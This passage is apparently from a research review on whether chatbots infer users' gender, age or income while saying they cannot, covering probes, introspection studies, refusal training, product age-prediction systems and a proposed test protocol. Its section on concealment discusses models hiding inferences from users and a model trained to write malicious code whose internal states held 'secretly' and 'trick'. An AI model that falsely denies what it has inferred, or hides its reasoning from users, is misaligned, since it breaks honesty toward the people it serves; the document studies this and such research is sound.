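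The chart's caption instead describes these numbers as shares of *stereotypical* recommendations. On that reading, 62.5% of users with female-associated sports would have been recommended the female-stereotyped job, and only 37.5% the male-stereotyped one. The choice of sport changes the share of male-stereotyped jobs by about 20 percentage points on the first reading and 45 on the second.

The second reading seems more likely. When users stated their gender to GPT-OSS, the open model in the same test, the figures were 68.1% for men and 61.8% for women, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe as stereotyping. If these were the shares of men and women who were recommended male-stereotyped jobs, the model would hardly be treating them differently. On either reading, the sport affected GPT-5's advice.

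GPT-5 declined to use gender as a reason for choosing a job when a user mentioned his gender, but its advice followed gender stereotypes when the prompt contained a clue associated with gender. This inconsistency does not show that GPT-5 denies knowing a user's gender and then acts on it. A user who writes "as a man" has already stated his gender, and neither version of the test asked GPT-5 what gender it took the user to be, so there is no stated belief to compare with the advice. A user who saw only the refusals could wrongly conclude that GPT-5's career advice is free of gender stereotypes.

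The two versions may also differ in more than the mention of gender. The published prompt for the memory version includes an instruction to reply only with the job that suits the user, which leaves the model little room to ask for context. The published example of the other version has no such instruction. If the full prompts differed in this way, some of the contrast between refusing and answering comes from that instruction.

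It is also uncertain whether the sport affected the advice through gender. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti picked sports by the gender that their probes read from them, but people who box and people who dance may also enjoy different kinds of work, and an adviser who ignored gender could still use this. A version of the experiment in which a woman boxes and a man dances, with their genders stated in the memory, would help to separate the effect of gender from that of the sport's other associations.

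In the test, the system prompt told GPT-5 not to disclose what was in memory, so the user would have seen a job title and no sign that a hobby had contributed to it. Even without such an instruction, the clue could come from a conversation the user had long forgotten. By June 2024, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note, ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15% of its users, and in 2025 it began to draw automatically on all of a user's past conversations.

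A first name in its memory changed which sports GPT-OSS recommended. One study gave the model one of ten names and asked 50 times per name for a sport to try. The model suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male-sounding ones.

### Models that report what they inferred

In August 2026, the researcher who ran the minimal-pair experiment on small open models tested three commercial ones: GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. In the most relevant test, two invented users each talked to the model over several turns. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same question about salary. The researcher waited until after this to ask the model to estimate the user's income.

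| Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer | User who mentions Aspen | User who works double shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended salary | about $147,500 | about $145,000 |
| Estimate of the user's current income | $800,000 to $1 million | about $85,000 |

The income estimates differed about tenfold, while the recommended salaries differed by about 2%. Claude showed the same general pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to give a figure but cited "Aspen" and "boarding school" as cues.

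Gemini and Claude stated their inference about the user when asked directly, but their advice barely reflected it. This is the reverse of the gap that Neplenbroek and colleagues found in small models. A researcher who had looked only at the salary advice would have concluded that Gemini hadn't noticed the difference between the users. GPT-5.6 withheld its estimate but didn't deny having evidence, and a user told that "Aspen" was a cue can easily work out the estimate.

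The test doesn't show that Gemini had estimated either user's income when it gave the salary advice, because the question about income came later. The right salary to ask for depends mostly on the job and the market, so good advice to the two users might differ very little even if the model wasn't suppressing a stereotype. The lower income estimate, $85,000, seems high for someone who struggles to heat an apartment. The salary question may have raised it by implying that the user was a candidate for a job paying around $145,000.

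The researcher found similar restraint with names. When the models wrote stories, they gave a character called José an income of around $42,000 and one called Wei around $111,000. When users with these names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for both, as they did for Emily and Lakisha. In a test about chest symptoms, all 40 answers told the user to take the symptoms seriously and get checked, whatever the name. That is reassuring, but the test used at least six names, so each had only about seven answers. If a model dismissed the symptoms of users with one of these names a tenth of the time, there would still be about a even chance of seeing no dismissals in seven answers.

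Requests about taste gave different results. One user asked for a book recommendation in a chatty message with a smiling emoji and two exclamation marks, and another asked bluntly. The models were more likely to recommend romance to the chatty user and science fiction and thrillers to the blunt one. When the researcher asked the models to describe the chatty user, they consistently answered that this was probably a woman, sometimes citing the emoji or the writing style. Travel advice changed similarly, with more about safety and wellness for users who seemed feminine and more about surfing and nightlife for those who seemed masculine.

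In the book test, the model's stated belief and revealed belief agree, and the model can name its evidence. Users could have found out what the chatbot had inferred about them by asking. As the researcher acknowledges, this agreement doesn't prove that the inferred gender changed the recommendation. The model might have suggested a light book because the message was cheerful, and guessed the user's gender only when asked to describe the user.

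The researcher tentatively suggests that later training left the models' stereotypes in place but limited where they affect answers. Answers about salaries, medical advice and careers showed little effect, while those about books, gifts and holidays showed more. The GPT-5 test seems to contradict this for careers, but it forced a choice between two jobs and gave only one personal fact about the user in the system prompt, so even a weak association could determine the answer. GPT-5 is also older than the three models tested in August.

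These tests were informal. The write-up gives the number of answers only for the chest symptoms, and the researcher identified stereotypes partly by personal judgement and partly by asking Claude to assess the answers. We therefore can't tell from these tests how often each model reports an inference, but a few clear cases are enough to show that not all commercial chatbots are reluctant to describe the user.

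### Guesses about people who gave no clue

A model that readily names a user's gender may not have inferred it from anything. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 models 212 questions that reveal nothing obvious about the person asking, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" They asked each model to work out the person's gender, race, income, type of location and education, with two options for each. They measured how often it chose one of them:

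response rate = questions for which the model names a value / all questions

The study treats a rate of zero as ideal because the questions contain no real evidence. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 came close to 100%, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. Most models favoured the same profile of a white, urban, educated man with a high income. But for the cruise question, the guess was a woman, on the grounds that women are more likely to plan leisure travel in advance.

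The high rates are largely due to the prompt, which instructs the model to choose "the best options" and offers only two per attribute, such as male and female, without an "unknown". A model that follows these instructions has to guess, and its guess doesn't show that it would assume anything about the user in an ordinary conversation.

Panda and colleagues also tried a second prompt, which told the models to avoid stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if there were no clear clues. Guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, even in models that had named a gender nearly every time with the same evidence about the user. Because the prompt made both changes at once, the test can't show whether the drop came from the warning against stereotypes or the option to answer "Unknown".

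GPT-5 is right to abstain on the cruise question, and GPT-4.1 mini's confident profile is not a more accurate report of a user model. Before counting a refusal as evidence of a gap, researchers have to show that the conversation contained something to infer from.

The researchers then tested whether the guesses affect ordinary answers. They had three models answer each question once without mention of gender, once for a man and once for a woman. If a model had guessed that a question came from a man, they expected its neutral answer to resemble its answer for a man. When GPT-4.1 mini had guessed a man, its neutral answers had an average distance of 0.93 from its answers for men and 0.96 from its answers for women. Panda and colleagues conclude that the guessed gender implicitly affects the neutral answers.

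That conclusion is doubtful for two reasons. First, the topic could explain the pattern without any assumption about the user, because a question about software may prompt the guess "male" and also have a standard answer that needs little change for a man. Second, distances above 0.9 would be surprisingly large for answers that share most of their content, as the three in the published examples do. If the numbers are similarity scores instead, the neutral answers were closer to the version for the *other* gender, the opposite of what the researchers conclude.

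### Age estimates made outside the chat model

All of these tests treat the chatbot as a single language model, but a commercial product can include other systems that estimate things about its users. For example, in January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a separate model on ChatGPT's consumer plans that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). It uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and usage patterns over time.

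By November 2026, OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also listed the general topics a user talks about. The system can classify an account as a teenager's even if the user gave an adult's date of birth at sign-up, and the classification can change with new predictions. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users whom the system estimates to be under 18 in a version of ChatGPT with stronger protections, which it announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*.

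Users can see in their account settings, without asking the chatbot, whether ChatGPT treats them as under 18 or as 18 and over. An adult wrongly treated as under 18 can correct this by verifying their age with a selfie or an identity document through Persona, an outside company. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age.

OpenAI applies the safer settings when it is unsure of a user's age or has incomplete information, so an adult may get teen protections without the system having estimated that they are under 18. An "under 18" label in the settings therefore shows how the product treats the user, which may differ from the system's best guess about their age.

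It isn't clear whether the chat model is given the category. The company's descriptions of age prediction explain what the system does with an account, but not what the chat model receives. Two OpenAI documents offer some indirect evidence that the category reaches the model in some form. *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists different "model instructions" for adults and teens, with additional safeguards for teens. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes safeguards that guide the model to take extra care with subjects such as self-harm and romantic roleplay when the user is under 18. But heise online's *Youth protection* notes that the company doesn't fully explain how these written rules reach the chatbot.

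How one should judge a reply like "I don't know how old you are" depends on how the company applies its age estimate. If the model's instructions state that the user is probably a minor, the reply is false. If they only list subjects to avoid, the model might infer the reason, but nobody has told it the user's age. If only a separate filter uses the estimate, the chat model may have no access to it, so the reply can be true even though the company has an estimate. Outsiders could get some evidence of which case applies by asking "How old am I?" in new chats on adult and teen accounts, with memory off.

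Anthropic handles age differently because it doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude's consumer product. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, it looks for signs that a user may be a minor and disables accounts on that basis. Users can recover their accounts by verifying their age through another company, Yoti. The Miami Herald reported that a new section on age checks in Anthropic's privacy policy, published in June 2026, was due to take effect on July 8.

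Claude doesn't need to know anything about a user's age for Anthropic to disable their account, since a separate system can make that decision. Anthropic already uses a small, separate AI model to scan conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. If Anthropic's age checks work similarly, Claude could truthfully tell a user that it has no estimate of their age shortly before the company suspends the account because it concluded that the user is a teenager.

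Even full access to the chat model's activations might not reveal the product's estimate of a user's age. For example, the hours at which someone uses ChatGPT affect the age prediction but may not appear in the text that the chat model processes. A probe might then find no trace of them, and a user who wanted to know the estimate would have to look in the account settings.

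## Why a model may decline to say

A chatbot may reply "I can't know your gender" for at least six reasons. The table gives the mechanism behind each and a result that would distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | Mechanism | Distinguishing result |
|---|---|---|
| Training against guesses | Developers reward the model for refusing to guess sensitive traits | It refuses to guess gender or race but guesses harmless traits from equally good clues |
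| Caution | A wrong guess costs more than silence | It answers once the evidence is strong enough or a mistake is cheap |
| Stock reply | The wording of the question triggers a fixed sentence | The sentence appears even when the user has already stated the attribute, and rewording the question removes it |
| No access | The activations encode the attribute in a form that the model can't put into words | No wording gets a correct answer, yet the attribute still affects advice |
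| No belief | The probe picks up wording or word associations | The probe's reading predicts neither the advice nor the answer to any question |
| Concealment | The model works to keep the user from learning what it has inferred | Its activations or written reasoning show an aim to hide, which is missing when it truly doesn't know |

### Training against guesses about people

Developers can train a model to refuse questions about sensitive traits, whether or not it could infer the answers. OpenAI did this for speech with GPT-4o, which receives the sound of a voice as well as the words. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report on the model, divides guesses about a speaker into two classes. *Ungrounded inferences* are guesses that OpenAI thinks audio alone can't support, such as those about race, occupation, intelligence and gender identity. *Sensitive trait attributions* are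 guesses that audio could support, such as those about accent or nationality.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse the ungrounded inferences and to hedge on the others, for example by saying that someone sounds like they have a British accent. In OpenAI's tests, an early version followed these rules 60% of the time and the released version 84%. Neither list of examples mentions age.

GPT-4o could answer some of the questions it refused. For *The Model Hears You* (2025), researchers played it the same sentences in 23 female and 20 male synthetic voices, including a sentence about a love of rock climbing. They asked in three ways whether the speaker was male or female, once requesting a best guess even if the model wasn't sure, and it refused every time. When they told it to sort climbers into a male and a female division, it chose the right one 90.7% of the time.

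Both tests used the same recordings, so GPT-4o had the information when it refused. Caution doesn't explain the difference well either. When another prompt asked for a student's gender to help decide on a punishment for breaking the school dress code, GPT-4o answered with 93.2% accuracy, even though a mistake could do real harm.

A blanket refusal can also include questions that the model can't answer correctly. GPT-4o refused every plain question about a speaker's ethnicity. With altered prompts, it answered more often. Its answers about Black speakers were right 91% of the time, but it was never right about Middle Eastern, Native American or Pacific Islander speakers. These percentages are rough because there were only ten recordings per group.

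This is good evidence that training against guesses can stop a model from giving an answer it has, but it concerns voices and a model from 2024. A voice is much stronger evidence of gender than an interest in clothing design, and rules for speech may not apply to typed conversations. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's general rulebook, the Model Spec, as its formal framework for model behaviour. Even an explicit rule against guessing a user's gender would show only what a developer wanted, not whether training on that rule causes the refusals.

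In text, GPT-5's refusals to choose a job for users who stated their gender look like the result of similar training, although the model was declining to use a trait rather than to guess it. This explanation fits Llama 3.1 8B less well. When Choi and colleagues asked it about users who had hinted at their traits, it did well on religion and worse on gender. Religion is at least as sensitive as gender, so a general rule against guessing sensitive traits should have affected both.

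### Caution about a wrong guess

Suppose a model is 75% sure that the user is a woman. Let a correct guess be worth 1 and silence 0, and let a wrong guess cost 4, because people mind being taken for the wrong gender more than they enjoy a correct guess. The average result of guessing is then:

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25

Silence is better here, even though the guess would be right 75% of the time. If a right guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores −c and silence scores 0, guessing is better than silence only when the probability of being right is above c / (1 + c), which is 80% in this case. The model doesn't have to calculate this, because training that penalises wrong guesses more heavily than silence would push it towards the same behaviour.

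Suppose a model assigns a 75% probability to the user being a woman, and the hedged guess "probably a woman, but I'm only going by your hobbies" scores 0.8 when right and −2 when wrong. The average score is then 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.1, so a hedged guess is better than saying nothing. Caution can therefore explain "I'd rather not guess", but it doesn't explain "I have no information about you" well, because that statement is false in this case.

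A cautious model should also be more willing to talk about a user's age than their gender, as long as the question lets it give a range. A model that is unsure of someone's age can widen the range until it is nearly certain, for example by saying "probably over 30", but it can't do that with gender.

In experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B usually named the gender of men and women who had stated it, but almost never did so when the conversation topics only hinted at it. This is roughly how a cautious model would behave, but so would a model trained to repeat facts about the user and never infer them. Giving the model clues of increasing strength would distinguish these explanations, because a cautious model should start to answer at some point before the user states the fact.

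GPT-4o's voice mode also shows signs of caution. In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked it to judge whether two recordings had the same speaker, and it refused much more often on some datasets than on others. They suspect that the instructions or the recording quality caused this difference, and suggest that training may have taught the model to avoid misleading users when a case is difficult.

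### A fixed reply to a familiar question

A chatbot may have learned to answer "What is my gender?" by saying it has no access to personal data. If the question alone is enough to produce that answer, the contents of the user model don't affect it, so the answer could be true only by coincidence.

GPT-4o's refusals were often like this. Lin and colleagues found that it refused harmless tasks such as counting the speakers in a recording, often with apologies so similar that they could detect refusals by searching for "sorry" or "apologize". It also refused to classify speakers by age. Age isn't among OpenAI's published examples, so this may be a side effect of training on other traits, though the lists of examples may not be complete.

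Among the small open models, Gemma 2 9B provides the best evidence that a refusal can be a stock reply. It never gave the income level that users had stated six rounds earlier, and caution doesn't explain withholding something the user has already said. Steering also improved its advice much more than its direct answers, as expected if those answers hardly depend on its model of the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues expected refusals and included indirect questions partly because these were more likely to get around safety training.

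If a model declines because the question contains the word "my", asking about "this author" instead should avoid the refusal. In a 2024 experiment, researchers gave GPT-3.5 an average of 300 words from each of 300 old dating profiles and asked, "Is the author of the preceding text male or female?" It was right 86% of the time, compared with about 50% for always giving the more common answer. Removing profiles with words that give the gender away had lowered its accuracy by only two points. On student essays about set topics, it was right 80% of the time.

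The experiment can't show whether GPT-3.5 would have answered if these people had asked it their gender. The prompt described the model as an assistant that works out facts about authors and answers in single words, and it included examples of such answers. The researchers read the answer from the probabilities of the possible labels, so they would have missed some tendency to decline. They expected chat training to give the user a role that other authors don't have, but they didn't compare users with other authors.

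Llama 3.1 8B almost never named a race when users asked "What is my race?" after conversations on stereotyped topics, but it rarely avoided multiple-choice questions about "this user". This rough comparison suggests that models answer questions about someone else more readily than questions about "me", although the list of options may matter more than the pronoun. GPT-4o's voice mode is a counterexample, since it also refused plain questions about "the speaker".

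### Whether models can report their own states

*Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, an essay on what language models infer about authors, suggests that a model may have trouble putting its knowledge into words, much as people often have little conscious access to what they perceive in a picture. Researchers call the ability to report on one's own internal states *introspection*.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two early experiments and calls the overall evidence mixed. Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a different model that predicted the first model's behaviour from the same training data. Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage when they asked models for judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own word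 probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a more direct method called *concept injection*. Lindsey added a vector representing a known concept, such as bread, to the model's activations, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept.

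*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examined whether models that pass this test are detecting the injection itself. The researchers added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these trials as injections too. Neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer, so they may notice only that something is unusual.

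In another kind of introspection test, a model has to predict labels that researchers have computed from its activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, and these predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. If the input is enough to predict the label, a correct report doesn't show that the model used its internal states. The text-only floor reveals the same problem in probes.

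Poor introspection is a weak explanation for a model's silence about a user's gender, however, because the model can answer "What is my gender?" without examining its own states. It can reread the conversation, as it would if a stranger had written it. Singh and colleagues mention a similar account of human self-knowledge, in which people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. Poor introspection should make it much harder to answer "Did my race influence your recommendations?", which asks about the cause of an earlier reply.

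Answering a direct question requires the attribute to reach the part of the computation that chooses the words. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, show that information may not reach that part even when it is easy to find. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered the activations of one, and asked the model which one they had altered. On the same trials, they trained a probe to find the altered sentence.

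| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, a simple classifier could read information inside the model almost perfectly, but the model couldn't report any of it. Further training closed most of this gap. The finished model's accuracy also depended on which layer the researchers altered, and was only 37.7% when they altered a later one. These alterations were four times the size of a typical activation, so the figures may not apply to what a model infers in ordinary use.

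*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, identifies a part of the activations that the model can readily put into words. The researchers found it by measuring the average effect of activations on each word's probability across many texts. This part holds only 6% to 7% of the variation in a concept's representation, but it largely controls what the model reports. The researchers asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the verbalizable part for that of another item put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

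A probe that reads all the activations could therefore detect an attribute in the part that the model can't easily report. The attribute could still affect what the model writes. In one test, Claude read a Spanish passage while researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the part that it can report. Claude then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Similarly, a chatbot might adjust its tone to a user's apparent gender but be unable to use that information when asked about the user.

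But a question can bring information into the verbalizable part of a model's internal state. Claude can break lines at the right width without a character count appearing there. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, the count appeared and Claude gave it. If a model handles a user's gender the way Claude handles line length, asking about it should be enough to make it reportable, unless something blocks the answer.

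Two studies of injected concepts found mechanisms that can block a report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B answers "no" by default unless earlier signs of an injection suppress that answer. When the researchers removed a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that chat training teaches models to deny having thoughts. That training also has a benefit, since the base model, which lacks it, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one.

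*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division in Llama 3.1 8B and two other small models. The researchers asked each model which of ten words they had altered, with "none" as a possible answer. A group of 32 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, influenced whether a model reported any change. One or two later heads helped select which word it named. Resetting those 32 heads suppressed reports even when the later heads supplied the altered word's location, so a model's internal states can contain the answer most of the way through the network even when it outputs "none".

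When a model doesn't state a user's gender, these results make it more plausible that something blocks the answer than that the model can't access the information. The comparison is only an analogy, because nobody injects the user's gender in an ordinary chat. Qwen3 8B's trouble with harmless questions about authors suggests that small models may also have problems with access.

### When there is nothing to report

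A model's silence needs no explanation if the model hasn't inferred anything and the probe is misleading. In an extreme example, Rubin and colleagues ran their test on a version of OLMo with random weights, which had learned nothing. A probe still found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled the labels. The alteration leaves a trace that a classifier can learn to recognise, but it would be odd to say that a random network believes, say, that the fourth sentence was altered.

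Probes for user attributes can mislead in a similar way. Some classify the user as "male" or "child" from neutral conversations, where the right answer is "I don't know."

If the probe's reading doesn't correspond to anything the model uses, the model's advice shouldn't change when the reading does. Gemma's results for stereotypically Asian topics come close to this pattern. For Hispanic topics, Llama's advice did change with the reading, though a word association could have changed both.

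### What concealment would require

A model conceals the user's gender if it has inferred it and gives a misleading answer to hide that inference from the user. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* lists reasons to deceive the user among the possible causes of a model's silence, but only as a suggestion. If a probe reads "female" and the model answers "I can't know that", the answer could just as well be a trained refusal or a stock reply.

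Training can produce something like concealment, as the gender-hiding versions of Gemma show. Any other evidence of concealment would have to come from the process that produces the denial. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example from a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. The words "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the part of its activations that it could put into words, even when its output didn't mention them.

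Researchers could take the same reading of an ordinary chatbot's internal states while it says that it can't know the user's gender. If "female" appeared with words about hiding, and those words were absent when the chatbot had no clues about gender, concealment would be a serious possibility. If "female" appeared without them, a blocked answer would be enough to explain the denial.

The behaviour of ordinary chatbots gives little reason to suspect concealment. Some commercial models readily described the user when asked, and Llama 3.1 8B's stories and advice sometimes revealed its assumptions. Rewarding a model for refusing to guess is enough to make it refuse, even if it has no aim of keeping the user uninformed.

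### The likeliest explanations for gender and for age

For gender, the best explanation depends on the model. Training against guessing almost certainly explains GPT-4o's refusals about voices, because OpenAI described the training and the model could tell the speakers' gender. A stock reply is the best explanation for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 8B's failure to state a gender after stereotyped topics is probably due to caution or a tendency to repeat only stated facts. Lack of access to the encoded information is less likely to be the main cause in any of the three models, but it can't be ruled out for Gemma, because its advice and its direct answers may depend on different parts of the activations.

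In many conversations, a model that says it doesn't know the user's age may have no better answer. Gemma repeated a stated age far more often than a stated gender, so it seems less reluctant to talk about age. The evidence that models infer age well is also weaker. When GPT-3.5 had to say whether the author of a dating profile was over 30, it was right 66% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 53% of the time. Its probabilities were slightly worse than using the share of each age group.

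Llama 3.2 3B called almost every user a child and never declined to answer, so neither refusal training nor caution explains its answers. The form of the question probably explains part of the problem, and poor access to internal states may explain some of the rest.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same reply. Training against guesses may produce a stock reply, which the model may then give whether or not it has inferred the user's gender. This overlap makes experiments harder to interpret. If researchers remove the refusal direction and the model still says "I don't know", refusal training may still have been one of two causes, each sufficient to produce that reply.

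## How to test for a gap

Each explanation for why a model doesn't report something about a user predicts a different combination of results, so a useful test takes all the measurements on the same conversations. None of the studies of user models described so far does this with all the necessary controls. The closest published design, in Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (2026), tests a different judgement. Laubrock asked six open base models and their chat-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and trained probes on activations from the same prompts. The probes distinguished the human and AI texts well, but the models' answers did not, and the models often rated the AI texts as less AI-like than the human ones.

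The protocol below adapts that design to a user's gender. It needs an open-weight model and modest hardware. For *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ran models of up to 14 billion parameters on a single graphics card.

### Conversations from people who reported their gender

The labels should come from real users' self-reports, because role-played users write in ways that give the attribute away. PRISM and *Talk2AI* (2026) are two sources. *Talk2AI* is a public dataset of 3,080 persuasive conversations, four per participant, with each participant's gender and date of birth.

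The tester then removes every conversation in which the user discloses their gender, whether by a statement ("as a mum"), a name or, in a language like Italian, a word ending. If a disclosure stays in, the model may answer correctly just by repeating it, and the probe may be detecting only those words. A keyword search will find most disclosures, and someone should read a sample of the remaining conversations.

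Probes can also use text length to predict the label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) matched text lengths across its two classes to prevent this. If the men in a dataset write longer messages than the women, the same matching will show how much of a probe's score depends on length.

Each person's conversations must all go into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the probe could use someone's habits to match them to their label from the training data. Laubrock follows the same rule for texts that share a source.

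### Several ways of asking

No single wording shows what a model can say about its user, so the tester asks in several forms.

| Form | Example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Open, as a fact | "What is my gender?" | Shows what an ordinary user would be told |
| Open, as a guess | "What gender do you think I am?" | The user's not having said is no longer a reason to decline |
| Multiple choice | The same question with a list of genders | Gets an answer from a model that would otherwise decline |
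| With confidence | "Give your best guess and the chance that it is right." | Shows whether the surer guesses are the better ones |
| About the author | "What is the gender of the person who wrote these messages?" | Avoids a stock reply that the word "my" might trigger |

The tester asks each question in a fresh copy of the conversation. The question and its answer become part of the text, so a probe applied to activations recorded afterwards could detect the model's own reply.

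For multiple choice, the tester shuffles the options and runs one version with "can't tell" on the list and one without. The model's preference is easiest to measure from its probabilities:

score = log P("female") − log P("male"), averaged over the orders of the options

This score means little if the model gives both answers a low probability. Laubrock left a condition out of the main comparisons if the two answers' combined probability was below 30%.

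In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, the model with the lowest accuracy also had the highest confidence. The tester therefore shouldn't read "90% sure" as a 90% chance of being right, but can still check whether accuracy rises with confidence.

It also helps to repeat the multiple-choice question with a few labelled conversations in front of it. The probe learns from thousands of labels, so comparing it with a model that gets none is unfair. Laubrock used 2, 8 or 16 examples, half from each class, drawn from sources other than the text in question.

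### Scoring the replies

For the open questions, the tester separately counts right answers, wrong answers, refusals to guess, and denials. Ambiguous replies about "personal data" get their own category. Two people should independently classify a sample of the replies to see how often they agree.

Forced choices need a different treatment, because accuracy mixes what the model can tell with its habit of preferring one answer. Suppose a model answers "female" for everybody but gives the word a higher probability when the user is a woman. Its accuracy is about 50%, although its probabilities contain information about gender. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates the two by measuring *sensitivity* apart from *bias*. Laubrock computes sensitivity from the AUC, which here measures how well the model's scores rank women above men:

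d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

The function z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives about 1, and a negative d′ means the model tends to rank users in the wrong order. This calculation would have been informative for the small Llama model that called almost every user a child and the 70B model that was right about gender 6% of the time.

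### Training the probe on other data

The tester should train the probe on one dataset and test it on another. In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), probes for harmful requests were right more than 98% of the time on data like their training data. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, no probe exceeded 44% accuracy, and one scored zero.

Those collections contained only harmful requests, so a probe whose dividing line was in the wrong place could score zero even if it still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a smaller loss using AUC, which does not depend on the dividing line. When it left out each of 29 datasets in turn, the best probe's AUC fell from 0.998 to an average of 0.918. A tester should report both AUC and accuracy with a fixed dividing line, especially because gender probes can output "male" for neutral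 messages.

A probe can also use the topic of a conversation as a shortcut. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) kept whole types of scenario out of the training data so that a probe couldn't rely on recurring settings. With user data, one could leave all conversations about cooking out of the training data, for example, and test the probe on those.

The tester should also try several phrases for prompting the model to think of gender, not only "I think the gender of this user is", and report every result, since collecting more conversations would not correct for an unlucky choice of phrase. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and built them from 36 pairs of wordings around identical tasks. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical,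 with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. For different wordings, the similarity averaged 0.37. Depending on the wording, the probe's score rose or fell with model size.

### Baselines and control tasks

The probe's accuracy should be compared with two baselines, the score from always guessing the most common gender and the text-only floor. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about a model's internals only to the extent that its accuracy exceeds the higher baseline. The word counter that sets the floor should be trained on the same conversations as the probe. A second word counter, trained on part of the test dataset, provides a stricter comparison because it can learn that dataset's vocabulary.

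Garg recommends deciding what the floor may use before looking at any probe score, since a tester who decides afterwards can pick a weak baseline. Even a carefully chosen floor is a low estimate, because a better text classifier might raise it.

A *control task* checks for another problem, that the probe itself may be powerful enough to learn almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Their remedy is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy:

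selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe for a user attribute can be highly selective and still add little to what the user's wording reveals. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe classified emotions with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 10.6% for a probe trained on shuffled labels, which is a selectivity of 53 points. But a word-counting classifier reached 54.6%, so the probe improved on it by only 9 points, about a fifth of the possible improvement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far for user attributes when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property.

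Control tasks are more useful when their random labels follow a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes relied on a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position.

To check a probe for users' gender, the tester can give each topic one random label and train a probe to predict it. Any success on conversations from other people then comes from recognising topics. The tester can also shuffle the real gender labels among people who discussed the same topic. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can use only the fact that some topics attract more women than others. The real probe has to beat that probe's score to show that it separates men from women within a topic.

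Control scores can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one method did so well on random labels that it appeared to be the least selective, although other tests had found it to be the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help with a random task.

### Indirect questions with a check for built-in bias

The tester next measures the revealed belief, using requests such as an obituary or advice on what to wear. Some requests produce the same gender whatever the conversation was about. To find them, the tester sends each request with no conversation before it, then after conversations by many users, and discards the requests whose answers hardly vary. Judges who classify the answers shouldn't see the user's actual gender or the probe's reading.

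Even with the remaining requests, the probe and the answers will sometimes agree by coincidence. Suppose 70% of the answers assume a man and the probe reads "male" for 60% of users. If the two were unrelated, they would still agree in 54% of conversations:

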